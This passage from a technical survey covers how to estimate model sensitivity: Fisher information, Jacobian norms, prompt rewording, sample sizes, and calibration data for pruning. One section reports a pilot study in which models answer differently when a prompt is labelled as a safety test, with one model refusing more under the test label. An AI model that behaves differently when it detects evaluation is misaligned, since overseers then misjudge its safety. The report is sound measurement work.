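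The worst case is harder to estimate. Four rewordings drawn at random, the paper's recommended number, miss the tenth one about 66% of the time, and N's worst case then appears to be 0.01. Over a large dataset, draws that include the tenth rewording overstate the average and offset these misses, but nothing offsets them when estimating the maximum, because the largest value in a sample can never exceed the true worst case.

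The average therefore can't replace the worst case in a safety guarantee. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment* replaces the worst-case divergence with the average in its main theorem's upper bound on risk. Since the average can be smaller, the new bound doesn't follow. In the example, a guarantee based on N's average of 0.039 would not cover a user who chooses the tenth wording.

### Images and other continuous inputs

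For an image, a small change can be a little noise in every pixel, and calculus gives the average effect without trying any noise at all. The Jacobian J of the model at x is a table of slopes, in which J_ij is the rate at which the probability of output i changes as input value j changes. If we add independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every input value, the cross terms average to zero, as they did for noise in the weights, which leaves

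average squared change in the output probabilities ≈ σ² Σ J_ij².

The square root of that sum is the Jacobian norm. Like the true Fisher information, it needs no labels.

The two kinds of sensitivity can differ widely, as they do in the one-parameter model from the previous section, which gives answer 1 the probability sigmoid(θx) with θ = 1.

| Input x | Sensitivity to θ (true Fisher) | Sensitivity to x (Jacobian norm) |
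|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.354 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.278 |
| 4 | 0.283 | 0.025 |

The order is exactly reversed. A dataset with mostly inputs near 4 would make this model look sensitive to changes in its weight and robust to changes in its inputs, while a dataset of inputs near 0 would suggest the opposite.

Shu and Zhu point out that the Jacobian norm also depends on the input's units. Storing pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and adjusting the network to match, makes the norm 255 times smaller without changing the network's output for any picture. Comparing norms across datasets or models therefore makes sense only when the inputs are on the same scale.

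### Near the training data and away from it

The classic study of how this sensitivity varies with the input is *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, by Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018). They trained a simple network to classify handwritten digits until it got every training image right. Then they moved its input gradually around a loop through three training images, measuring the Jacobian norm along the way. Between those images, the input was a blend of digits that didn't look like any real digit.

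The norm dropped sharply near each training image and rose between them. It rose further when the three images showed different digits than when they showed the same digit, whose blends look more realistic. The norm stayed roughly level along random loops that passed near no real image. Novak and colleagues concluded that anyone comparing models by such a measure has to consider the input domain.

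This suggests that if the dataset resembles the training data, E_Q[s(x)] will underestimate the model's sensitivity in deployment whenever inputs there are less familiar. But the study used blended digits, which people don't send to deployed models, and it tested only fully connected networks, which are a simple design.

Shu and Zhu's later comparison is more realistic because it uses ordinary photographs, some that the network had trained on and some that it had not. Their measure corrects for the scaling problem. For ResNet50, the 95th percentile was about ten times as high on test images as on training images. For DenseNet121, which was more accurate and generally less sensitive, it was 0.352 on test images and 0.0078 on training images, a ratio of 45.

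The training and test images came from the same collection, so this gap can't be due to a difference in subject matter. Training on an image apparently makes a network less sensitive around that image in particular. An evaluation dataset that has leaked into a model's training data may therefore understate sensitivity, even if it matches deployment in every other respect. Shu and Zhu trained without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). Novak and colleagues found that augmentation lowers sensitivity, so the gap could be smaller for networks trained in the usual way.

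### Rewording prompts

A language model can produce so many possible answers that computing the divergence between two full distributions over them is usually impractical, so most studies record the answers and check whether they change. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, did this for nine open-weight models on six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science questions. They ran 100 examples from each dataset in 24 versions each, combining two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples in the prompt, three levels of random noise in the text and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. An example counted as consistent only if the model gave the same answer in all 24 versions.

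Across the model–dataset pairs, consistency was about 1.05 points higher for each extra point of accuracy, and accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On the film reviews, the models were 95 to 97% accurate and consistent on 81 to 94% of examples. Consistency was lowest on the science questions, where average accuracy was 45%.

Part of this link is arithmetic, because each question has one right answer, so a model that answers all 24 versions correctly is automatically consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare the results with a baseline in which every version of every question has the same independent chance of being answered correctly, and the models do far better. But this shows only that a model's errors cluster on particular questions, which is expected when some questions are harder than others.

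The link matters for choosing a dataset whether or not it is arithmetic. A model's sensitivity on questions that are easy for it is a poor guide to its sensitivity on harder ones. If an evaluation dataset is easier than real use, as the generated questions were for the Warsaw chatbot, the estimate will probably be too low.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that robustness may need less separate measurement because it improves with performance. In their own results, however, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, scored within a point of each other on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. Comparing the two models on accuracy alone would miss this difference.

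Low sensitivity doesn't imply competence. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested 14 models on FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables taken from an earlier benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score, 0.63, but an accuracy of only 4%. The robustness score measures how much a model's score on each question varies between versions of that question, so a model that always fails counts as perfectly stable. Comparing the answers themselves would show whether the model fails in a different way each time. Similarly, the image classifier studied by Novak and colleagues misclassified most of the images with the highest Jacobian norms, but also some with extremely low ones.

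### Changes in the model and changes in the score

Some of the sensitivity researchers report may come from how they score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers with the usual automatic methods and again with a language model as judge, which saw the question, the correct answer and the response.

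The usual method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options instead of letting it answer freely. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 0.28 with this method and 0.005 with the judge. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates, which measures how consistently they rank the models, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. On mathematics problems, where the automatic scorer could recognize equivalent expressions, its rank correlation was 0.96, about the same as the judge's. Rigid matching therefore appears to cause the variation, and a well-designed automatic scorer avoids it.

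Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact. That is convincing for overall accuracy, but expected sensitivity concerns changes on individual inputs, which can cancel out in the overall score. If one rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although 20 answers have changed. This happened in their own human check, in which people graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 ARC-Challenge questions under all 12 templates. For 14% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct, even though overall accuracy barely moved. The figure was 27% across all six benchmarks and 48% for the graduate-level science questions.

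Requiring agreement across 12 templates is strict, because a single mismatch counts against a question. But it also misses some changes, since two different wrong answers count as agreement.

Measuring KL divergence on the raw outputs avoids the need for a scorer but can exaggerate sensitivity in another way. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 90% of the time and "It is Paris" 10% of the time, and a rewording reverses those shares. The KL divergence is 1.76 nats, although both answers mean the same thing. It falls to zero if we add up the probabilities of equivalent answers before comparing the two distributions. Grouping answers this way never increases the KL divergence, so the raw value is an upper limit on the change in meaning. However, a person or a model has to decide which answers are equivalent.

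Models used as judges are also sensitive to wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 of them on 880 items, asking, for instance, whether a statement was "factually correct" and then whether it was "accurate". They also repeated each wording unchanged, because a judge may give different answers even to an identical prompt. They report the agreement between wordings minus the agreement between repeats.

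Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording reduced agreement on all four of their tasks, and on two of them by more than the threshold they had set for practical importance. The largest effect, about three times the next largest, was on the task where judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Because models from one company tend to share weaknesses, the main analysis grouped the judges by company, and two of the four claims did not hold up under this stricter test.

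This doesn't overturn the result on scoring. Hua and colleagues kept the judge's instructions the same across templates, and using a different judge model on ARC-Challenge hardly changed the scores. Checking an answer against a known correct one is also a much narrower task than rating coherence. The wording of the judge's instructions is a greater concern when no reference answer exists.

Repeated runs matter for any study of rewording. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran each of their 24 versions once, at temperatures above zero, so some of the inconsistency they found may be random variation rather than an effect of rewording. Subtracting the disagreement between repeated runs corrects for this, but only when the model is fairly stable. Suppose one judge's verdicts agree 98% of the time across repeats and 90% across wordings, while another's agree 70% and 68% of the time. The second loses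 only 2 points to rewording, compared with 8 for the first, because its agreement was already low. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where repeat agreement is below 90%.

### Prompts that look like tests

If a prompt in an evaluation dataset contains signs that it belongs to a test, a model may respond differently than it would to the same request from a user. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) measured this with 20 requests, ranging from instructions for making malware to a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. They worded each request in two ways and put one of three labels in front of it, describing it as part of an internal safety evaluation, as sent by a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request.

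Each model answered every combination seven times, for 840 answers in total. Another language model, which did not see the label, then sorted the answers into categories such as refusals and harmful answers. The table gives the differences in percentage points. Its middle column is the sum of two differences that Burnat and Davidson report.

| Model | Refusals, test minus live | Refusals, test minus standalone | Harmful answers, test minus live |
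|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-Instruct 7B | +4.3 | +11.8 | −3.6 |
| OLMo-3 base 7B | −10.7 | 0.0 | +5.7 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 24B | −15.0 | −3.6 | +12.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −8.9 | −3.2 | +9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −19.6 | +5.0 | +17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −7.1 | −3.2 | 0.0 |

OLMo-3-Instruct was the only model that behaved more cautiously under the test label than under the live one. Its base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, was more cautious under the live label, so the later training probably caused the change. A safety test with an obvious test label would make OLMo-3-Instruct look safer than it is with live users, and most of the other models look less safe than they are.

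The middle column complicates that reading. Real users don't announce that they are live, so the standalone label may be closer to ordinary traffic. Compared with that label, the test label changed refusals by at most 5 points in every model except OLMo-3-Instruct. So in the other models, most of the apparent effect of testing comes from the words "live interaction", which made them refuse more.

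The pilot is small, and 29 of OLMo-3-Instruct's 48 harmful answers came from a single request. When Burnat and Davidson had a second model, Llama Guard, grade the same answers, OLMo-3-Instruct still gave fewer harmful ones under the test label, but most of the contrasts with other models were no longer statistically significant. Llama Guard looks for unsafe content, and it flagged some refusals just because they named the dangerous thing they refused to help with.

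The label mentions safety as well as testing, and either could make a model cautious. Burnat and Davidson left checking whether the labels change behaviour more than ordinary rewording does for a larger planned study of 480 requests, so the differences could be ordinary prompt sensitivity. The averages are also signed, which means increases on some requests can cancel decreases on others, so Llama-3.1-70B's average of 0.0 doesn't show that the label had no effect.

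If the effect is real, averaging over more rewordings won't remove it, because signs of a test may be present throughout the dataset but rare in real use, whereas ordinary variations in phrasing occur in both (a later section covers how often models recognize tests). The pilot measured how the label changes a model's behaviour, but not whether it also changes the model's sensitivity to other changes in the input. To test this, one could compute s(x) twice for each request, once with the test label on every rewording and once without it, and compare the two averages.

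## Deciding how many examples are enough

The pilot on test labels used only 20 requests, and another 20 from the same source could have given a quite different result. The standard error measures how much an average varies from one sample to the next.

### The standard error

Suppose the n examples in a dataset are independent draws from Q, so that each s(x_i) has the same variance, Var_Q(s). The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the n values has variance n·Var_Q(s). Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves Var_Q(s)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

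SE = √( Var_Q(s) / n ) = SD / √n,

where SD is the standard deviation of s across inputs, which people usually estimate from the same examples. When n is large, the average is roughly normally distributed, and the range from 1.96 standard errors below it to 1.96 above contains E_Q[s(x)] in about 95% of samples.

*Two for the Price of One* (Makni, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2026), a paper on pruning language models, reports how closely the gradients of a half-pruned Llama model matched those of the original, with 1 meaning a perfect match in direction. The average was 0.524 over 1,000 web texts, with a standard error of 0.005, and 0.512 over 100 Wikipedia texts, with a standard error of 0.014. If both sources vary equally, the standard error for the smaller sample should be √10, or about 3.2, times as large by the formula, and the actual ratio is 2.8. These standard errors treat the pruned model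 as fixed, so they leave out the variation from using a different calibration set, which would have produced a slightly different model.

In the running example with input kinds A, B and C, the standard deviation between kinds is 0.083. With 1,000 examples, the estimate is 0.029 ± 0.005. This interval excludes the deployment average of 0.085 because it accounts only for sampling error.

Solving for n shows how many examples an interval of ±w requires:

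n = (1.96 · SD / w)².

If w is 10% of the average, this becomes n ≈ 384·(SD/mean)². The running example needs about 3,150 examples. If the three kinds had sensitivities of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, five examples would be enough under the same assumptions. No single sample size suits every measurement, because the required size depends on how much s varies relative to its average.

For input 4 of the one-parameter model, estimating the Fisher value to within 10% by drawing single answers from the model would take about 20,000 draws, but summing over both possible answers gives the exact value without sampling.

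### Skewed sensitivities

Kind C makes up 2% of the dataset but contributes 95% of the variance, so the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many C inputs the sample contains. Makni and colleagues describe 128 sequences of web text as a standard calibration set. A sample of 128 inputs from the running example would contain about 2.6 C inputs on average.

The chance that it contains none is 0.98^128, or about 7.5%. The sample then contains only A and B, so the estimate falls to about 0.017 and the sample's standard deviation falls too. As a result, the usual formula gives an interval of ±0.003 instead of the correct ±0.014. The interval 0.017 ± 0.003 excludes even the dataset's average of 0.029.

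When sensitivities are skewed, samples that happen to miss the large values have both an average that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. About 53% of samples of 128 inputs contain two or fewer C inputs, which typically gives an estimate of 0.026 or less. Only about 91% of the nominal 95% intervals contain 0.029, and almost all of the intervals that miss it are too low.

Real sensitivities can be very skewed, as they were for the ResNet50 classifier, so it helps to look at the most sensitive examples before trusting the formula. In the running example, trimming the top 2% as outliers would make the estimate look more stable, but it would also remove kind C and lower the average to 0.017.

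### Kinds of input that never appear

A sample with no C inputs still provides some information about how common they are. If a kind has share p in Q, the chance that n independent examples all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The largest share that would still leave a 5% chance of this happening satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: if a kind of input never appears among n examples, its share could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

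| Examples | 95% interval around 0.029 | Chance of drawing no C | Limit on the share of an unseen kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | ±0.029 | 52% | 9.4% |
| 128 | ±0.014 | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| 500 | ±0.007 | 0.004% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | ±0.005 | about 2 in a billion | 0.3% |

An unseen kind of input can matter even if its share is small. With 128 examples, an unseen kind could have a share of 2.3%, and if its sensitivity were 0.60, it would add 0.014 to an estimate of 0.017. KL divergence has no upper limit, so the rule can't bound the average without an assumption about how sensitive the unseen inputs might be. The rule also applies only to shares in Q, not those in deployment.

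### Related examples

Everything so far assumes independent examples. Rewordings of one prompt, questions from one user and tokens from one text tend to have similar sensitivities, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated examples.

Suppose the data come in clusters of m examples, with variance Var_Q(s) for each example and a correlation ρ between any two in the same cluster. The sum over one cluster has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, for a total of m·Var_Q(s)·(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Adding up the independent clusters and dividing by n² gives

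SE² = ( Var_Q(s) / n ) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 1,000 examples consist of 100 prompts in ten wordings each, and ρ is 0.5, the last factor is 5.5. The examples then give only as much precision as about 180 independent ones, and the interval in the running example widens from ±0.005 to ±0.012.

The effect can be much larger for tokens. Makni and colleagues' calibration set of 128 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, contains 262,144 tokens. If the correlation within a sequence, ρ, were only 0.01, they would be as informative as about 12,200 independent tokens. Longer sequences would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent tokens for 128 sequences cannot exceed 128/ρ, which is 12,800 here.

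When the clusters are equal in size, the simplest correction is to average s within each cluster and apply the ordinary formula to those averages, with n as the number of clusters. For the Warsaw chatbot survey, n would be 89, the number of students, instead of 322, the number of questions.

Clustering also affects how to divide a fixed number of model runs. Suppose sensitivity varies as much between prompts as between rewordings of the same prompt. Every prompt needs one run in its original wording, so 2,000 runs can cover 1,000 prompts with one rewording each or 400 prompts with four rewordings each. The second plan gives a 25% wider interval. One rewording per prompt is therefore better for estimating the overall average, although it gives little information about any single prompt.

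### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates sampling error without a formula. It draws n examples at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, and recomputes the estimate. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results serves as the interval. For clustered data, the bootstrap should draw whole clusters.

A bootstrap interval can be lopsided, which suits skewed data. If a sample of 128 contains one C input, about 37% of the resamples omit it and 26% include it more than once. The interval then runs from about 0.015 to 0.033, while the standard formula gives 0.013 to 0.031. But the bootstrap can only reuse examples in the dataset. If the sample contains no C inputs, the resamples won't contain any either, and the interval stays close to 0.017.

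### How many examples published studies needed

In *Affect and Effect*, Peire, Li and Schuller (2026) trained a small network to recognize emotions from EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They used the empirical Fisher to decide which parameters to protect as the network learned from each new person. The empirical Fisher needed at least about 500 samples to approximate the true Fisher information in both direction and size.

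A simple calculation suggests why the number might be in the hundreds. Each diagonal entry of the Fisher information is an average of squared gradients. If a gradient is normally distributed around zero, the standard deviation of its square is √2 times the mean, so 500 independent examples determine each entry to within about 12%. Gradients with heavier tails would require more examples.

The figure of 500 doesn't carry over directly to other models. Peire and colleagues cut their recordings into three-second windows that overlapped by one second, so 500 windows probably contain fewer than 500 independent examples. More data doesn't remove the error from using recorded labels. Peire and colleagues also caution that the approximation is unreliable even for a fully trained model.

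In van de Ven's comparison, too, 500 images did about as well as the full dataset. But that test didn't depend on the scale of the Fisher values, so it doesn't show that 500 examples are enough to estimate expected sensitivity in nats.

Makni and colleagues varied the number of calibration sequences used when removing half the weights from two language models. The table gives the pruned models' perplexity (lower is better) on C4 web text.

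| Calibration sequences | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21.11 | 22.43 |
| 64 | 20.11 | 21.95 |
| 128 | 19.47 | 21.74 |
| 256 | 19.13 | 21.66 |
| Unpruned model | 14.01 | 19.85 |

Each doubling of the calibration data helped less than the one before. For Llama, perplexity fell by about 1.0, then 0.6, then 0.3. If the gains kept halving, unlimited calibration data would lower perplexity by only about another 0.3, which is small compared with the remaining gap of 5.1 between the pruned and unpruned models. Makni and colleagues conclude that 128 sequences are a practical choice.

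That is reasonable for C4, but the calibration data also came from C4. On Wikipedia text, going from 128 to 256 sequences improved Llama's perplexity by 0.37, slightly more than the previous doubling had. The experiment also measures the quality of a pruned model, which can level off while the scores of individual weights are still changing.

### Totals and rankings

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied how 75 internal features of a small Llama model relate to its refusals. Each feature is a pattern in the model's activations, such as one that responds to requests about religious or ethnic groups. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the log-probability of the reply "I can't" from these features, then repeated the fit on three random samples of 2,000 harmful prompts.

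The overall direction of the weights was fairly stable. Between pairs of samples, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 (identical directions score 1), and 77 to 80% of the weights had the same sign. The top-ranked features were much less stable. Habibi and colleagues measured their overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. For the top five, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.67, or two to four shared features. For the top 20, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, or 11 to 14 shared features. One feature that detects general requests ranked second in one sample and fourth in another, but ranked outside the top ten in the third.

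All three samples came from the same pool of 5,500 harmful prompts, so any two would share about 730 prompts on average. Samples with no overlap would probably have agreed less. But regression weights are especially unstable scores, because weight can shift between features that tend to occur together. Habibi and colleagues call the comparison "indicative rather than conclusive" and recommend larger evaluation sets.

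Rankings need more data because they depend on small differences. In the calculation above for normally distributed gradients, 500 examples estimate each Fisher entry to within 12%, but the entries for two parameters with independent gradients must differ by about 18% to be ranked reliably. The total over all parameters can be far more precise because many errors cancel.

Errors in individual scores may not cancel in the total, because every score comes from the same examples. If each C input raised all the parameters' scores by the same factor, the total would depend heavily on how many C inputs were in the sample, but the ranking wouldn't change. Totals usually settle before rankings of parameters or features, but a few extreme inputs can make the rankings settle first.

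Some evidence appears to show that rankings settle easily. Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *GPrune-LLM*, ranked the neurons in each layer of a language model by importance. When they drew a new calibration sample from the same source, the median rank correlation with the old ranking was 0.98. (It was much lower when they changed the source, which the next section discusses.)

Two rankings with a correlation of 0.98 can still differ considerably. Under Spearman's formula, the usual one for rank correlation, the root-mean-square change in rank among N items is N·√((1 − 0.98)/6), or about 0.058N, which is about 580 places in a layer of 10,000 neurons. Someone removing the least important half of the neurons would make different choices mainly near the cutoff, where the neurons have similar scores anyway. But the correlation gives little assurance that the rankings agree on which 20 neurons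 matter most.

### When to stop

With skewed data, if you add examples only until the interval is narrow enough, you will tend to stop too early when the sample has missed the sensitive inputs. In the running example, a target of ±0.005 requires about 1,060 examples, but a sample of 128 with no C inputs would appear to meet it, with an interval of ±0.003 and an estimate of 0.017.

A safer rule starts by choosing the tolerance w according to how large an error would change the decision. The rule of three then gives a minimum sample size. If s_high is the highest sensitivity that an unseen kind of input might plausibly have, its possible contribution of (3/n)·s_high should be no larger than w, so

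n ≥ 3 · s_high / w.

With s_high = 0.60 and w = 0.005, the minimum is 360 examples, and the chance of missing C altogether is below 0.1%. The value of s_high should come from deliberately difficult inputs, because the sample may contain none.

From that minimum, the evaluator should keep doubling the sample until the 95% interval is within ±w at two successive sizes. The second check helps catch samples that contain some, but too few, highly sensitive inputs. Both the minimum and the interval should be calculated using clusters, not individual examples, as the unit.

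Rankings need a separate check, which is to split the clusters at random into two halves, rank the parameters or features on each half, and compare the parts of the rankings that affect the decision. For pruning, this means comparing the two sets of weights to be removed, and for a list of the five most important features, it means counting how many features the two halves' lists share. Because each half has less data, the full sample's ranking should be somewhat more stable than this comparison suggests.

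Liu and colleagues use a similar comparison between independent subsets to choose which of two calibration sources to use for scoring a group of neurons, preferring the one with the more repeatable ranking. Relying on repeatability alone is risky, because a source of near-identical texts would give very repeatable rankings even if it looked nothing like deployment inputs.

If the top of the list is still changing after all the examples have been used, the bootstrap can show how often each feature appears in the top five. The evidence that a feature belongs there is much stronger if it appears in 95% of resamples than if it appears in 40%, a difference that a single ordered list would not show.

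## Checking whether another dataset gives the same answer

Splitting a dataset in half or resampling it shows how much an estimate varies between samples from Q. Finding out how the estimate changes under another distribution requires repeating the measurement on data from that distribution.

Model compression is the largest source of evidence on this question. Engineers use one calibration set to estimate which parts of a model matter least, remove those parts or store them at lower precision, and then measure how much worse the model performs on other data.

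The experiment tests rankings better than magnitudes, because the choice of what to remove depends only on the order of the scores.

### How calibration data enter the estimate

A layer of a language model multiplies a list of input values, x, by a table of weights, W. If compression changes the weights by Δ, the layer's output changes by Δx. The squared size of that change is a sensitivity s(x), although it concerns the output of one layer and not that of the whole model. Averaging it over the calibration inputs gives

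average ‖Δx‖² = average of xᵀΔᵀΔx = Tr(Δ C Δᵀ), with C = average of xxᵀ.

Each entry C_ij is the average of x_i times x_j. The diagonal entries depend on how large each input value usually is, and the off-diagonal entries depend on which values rise and fall together. The calibration text affects the estimate only through C.

Many compression methods rely on this matrix or part of it. *Frequency Matters* (Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) describes GPTQ as rounding weights to minimize this layer error. Wanda, a pruning method, uses only the diagonal of C. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the overall size of its input on the calibration text, then deletes the weights with the lowest scores.

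Suppose an output depends on two inputs, with invented weights of 0.5 and 1. When a weight is deleted, the average squared change in the output is the weight squared times the average square of its input.

| Text | Average x₁² | Average x₂² | Cost of deleting the 0.5 weight | Cost of deleting the 1.0 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Conversations | 1 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

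Someone calibrating on the encyclopedia would delete the second weight and expect an error of 0.25. In conversations the error would be 2.25, nine times the estimate, and deleting the other weight would have been far better. But a new dataset can also change the size of the errors without changing their ranking. If both inputs were three times as large in conversations as in the encyclopedia, every error would be nine times as large, and the second weight would still be the better one to delete.

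### Cases where the dataset matters a great deal

In *GRASPrune*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) pruned LLaMA-2-7B to 80% of its size. Their method uses calibration text twice, first to learn which units to keep and then to learn a scaling factor for each remaining unit. The table shows the results when they varied the text for the first step and skipped the second step. PTB is the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

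| Text used to choose units | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on PTB | Perplexity on C4 | Mean accuracy, five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 6.94 | 63.83 | 11.58 | 62.1 |
| PTB | 12.77 | 11.99 | 12.97 | 59.4 |
| C4 | 8.64 | 43.87 | 9.34 | 60.8 |
| Unpruned model | 5.49 | 27.03 | 7.27 | 69.0 |

The scaling factors alone had a large effect. With the same units removed each time, perplexity on PTB was 48.18 when the factors came from WikiText-2 and 14.93 when they came from PTB. Mean accuracy was 61.4% with the WikiText-2 factors and 58.6% with the PTB factors.

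Both PTB-calibrated models have a much lower perplexity on PTB than the unpruned model. Preserving the unpruned model's behaviour couldn't have caused this drop, so the calibration step must also have fitted both models to the style of that corpus. Part of the difference in perplexity therefore comes from extra training and doesn't measure how sensitive the original model was.

Wang and colleagues call the scaling step reasonably robust because switching datasets changed accuracy by less than three points. The difference looks larger relative to the accuracy lost. The model lost 7.6 points with WikiText-2 scaling and 10.4 points with PTB scaling, over a third more.

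Results on a single task can vary far more than the average across tasks. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) pruned models with Wanda, using nine different calibration sets, and then tested whether they could classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Guessing would score about 50%. These are the accuracies for three of the models and four of the calibration sets.

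| Calibration set | OPT-6.7B | OPT-30B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 74.2 | 61.4 | 95.9 |
| C4 | 66.4 | 71.7 | 95.6 |
| WNLI (pronoun puzzles) | 52.5 | 86.1 | 59.8 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 61.2 | 74.5 | 50.0 |

OPT-6.7B scored 74% after calibration on WikiText-2 and between 52% and 67% with the other eight calibration sets. For OPT-30B, WikiText-2 was the worst of the nine, and WNLI, the worst for OPT-6.7B, was the best. A calibration set that works well for one model may therefore be a poor choice for another, even in the same family.

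Ding, Sun and colleagues recommend tailoring the calibration data to the task, but their own results show that this is harder than it sounds. SST-2 is one of the closest matches to Yelp among the nine datasets because both are sentiment tasks, yet calibrating on it left LLaMA-3-8B at chance. Datasets for the same task can still produce quite different activations.

Averaged over 24 tasks and three pruning methods, OPT-6.7B's accuracy ranged only from 52.1 to 54.1% across the calibration sets. Some of this apparent stability is uninformative. On WiC, a yes-or-no task about word meanings, the average across models stayed between 49.8 and 50.3% for every calibration set, which is about what guessing would give. If a model guesses both before and after pruning, its accuracy can't fall, so a flat score on WiC doesn't measure its sensitivity.

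### Cases where it matters little

When compression is light, different calibration datasets give similar results. Monaco and colleagues used Wanda to remove a quarter of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, calibrating separately on general text, mathematics, commonsense questions, logical inference, and knowledge and translation tasks. Mean accuracy on 11 tasks ranged from 62.3 to 62.8% with one way of selecting examples, and from 62.7 to 63.1% with another. The unpruned model scored 63.4%. Compared with general text, calibrating on mathematics raised accuracy on one set of mathematics problems by one to three points and lowered it on another by less than a point.

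Rankings of whole layers also change little from one dataset to another. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures a layer's importance by how much it increases the entropy, or spread, of the model's internal values. The order of the layers was largely the same on C4, WikiText, medical text and legal text. After the researchers removed 12 of the 32 attention layers, accuracy depended little on which text they had used to rank the layers.

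Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From LLMs to LRMs*, compared two pruning methods on a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions. One of them, ShortGPT, ranks layers by how much each changes the direction of its input, and removes those that change it least. The same seven layers ranked as least important on all five calibration sets, which ranged from C4 to the model's own instruction data. Only their order changed slightly, so removing a fifth of the model removed the same layers every time.

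SliceGPT, which removes directions in the model's internal space instead of whole layers, depended heavily on the calibration data. The unpruned model averaged 74.2% on seven classification tasks. With a fifth removed, its average fell to 64.3% after calibration on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, and to 52.1% after calibration on PTB, a drop more than twice as large.

The difference probably comes partly from how fine the choices are. ShortGPT picks six or seven adjacent layers out of 32, near the end of the network. SliceGPT chooses hundreds of directions out of thousands, many of which have similar scores. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the rankings of individual neurons changed much more between sources than between samples from one source.

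Stability across datasets doesn't show that a ranking is correct. Agreement between datasets is useful evidence only for a measure that also predicts damage. Ranking weights by size alone would give the same order on every dataset, because it uses no data. The two layer rankings above are both stable, but when Yang and colleagues used them to remove eight whole layers from Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on 11 benchmarks fell from 63% to 51% with the entropy ranking and to 38% with ShortGPT's.

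### Averaging over tokens and changing the text

Even within one dataset, an average could hide differences that matter for the ranking. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) tested this in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*. The residual stream is the list of values that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to. SliceGPT shrinks it by deleting the directions in which the calibration activations are smallest. If the columns of U are the deleted directions, the estimated error is Tr(UᵀCU), with the same C as before.

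That formula weights errors of equal size equally, whatever their direction. To correct this, Thrash and colleagues introduce a second matrix, H, the Fisher information for changes in the activations instead of the parameters. A small change r in a token's activations causes a KL divergence of about ½ rᵀHr in the model's output.

H differs for every token, and their calibration set has about two million tokens. Storing a large matrix for each is impractical, so they use one average H for each layer. For a single deleted direction, this replaces the average of a product (squared size of the deleted part times sensitivity) with the product of two averages.

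The product of the averages can differ considerably from the average of the products. Suppose the squared size of the deletion is 1 on half of the tokens and 9 on the rest, and the sensitivity is also 1 on half and 9 on the rest. The product of the averages is 5 × 5 = 25. The average of the products is 41 if the large deletions fall on the sensitive tokens, and 9 if they fall on the insensitive ones.

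To see whether this distorts the ranking, the researchers drew 128 tokens from the calibration set and estimated a separate H for each, using 64 samples per token from the model's output distribution. They then took many candidate sets of directions, rescaled them to have the same total activation error, and predicted the harm of deleting each set, once with the average H and once with the separate ones. Without the rescaling, candidates that delete more would have higher predicted harm both times, which would produce a correlation by itself.

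The two calculations correlated strongly at several layers, so averaging largely preserved the order of the candidates, which is needed to choose directions. The correlation would be just as strong if one calculation gave twice the values of the other, so it doesn't show that the magnitudes are right. All 128 tokens came from the calibration set, so the test supports averaging over one dataset but not applying that average to another.

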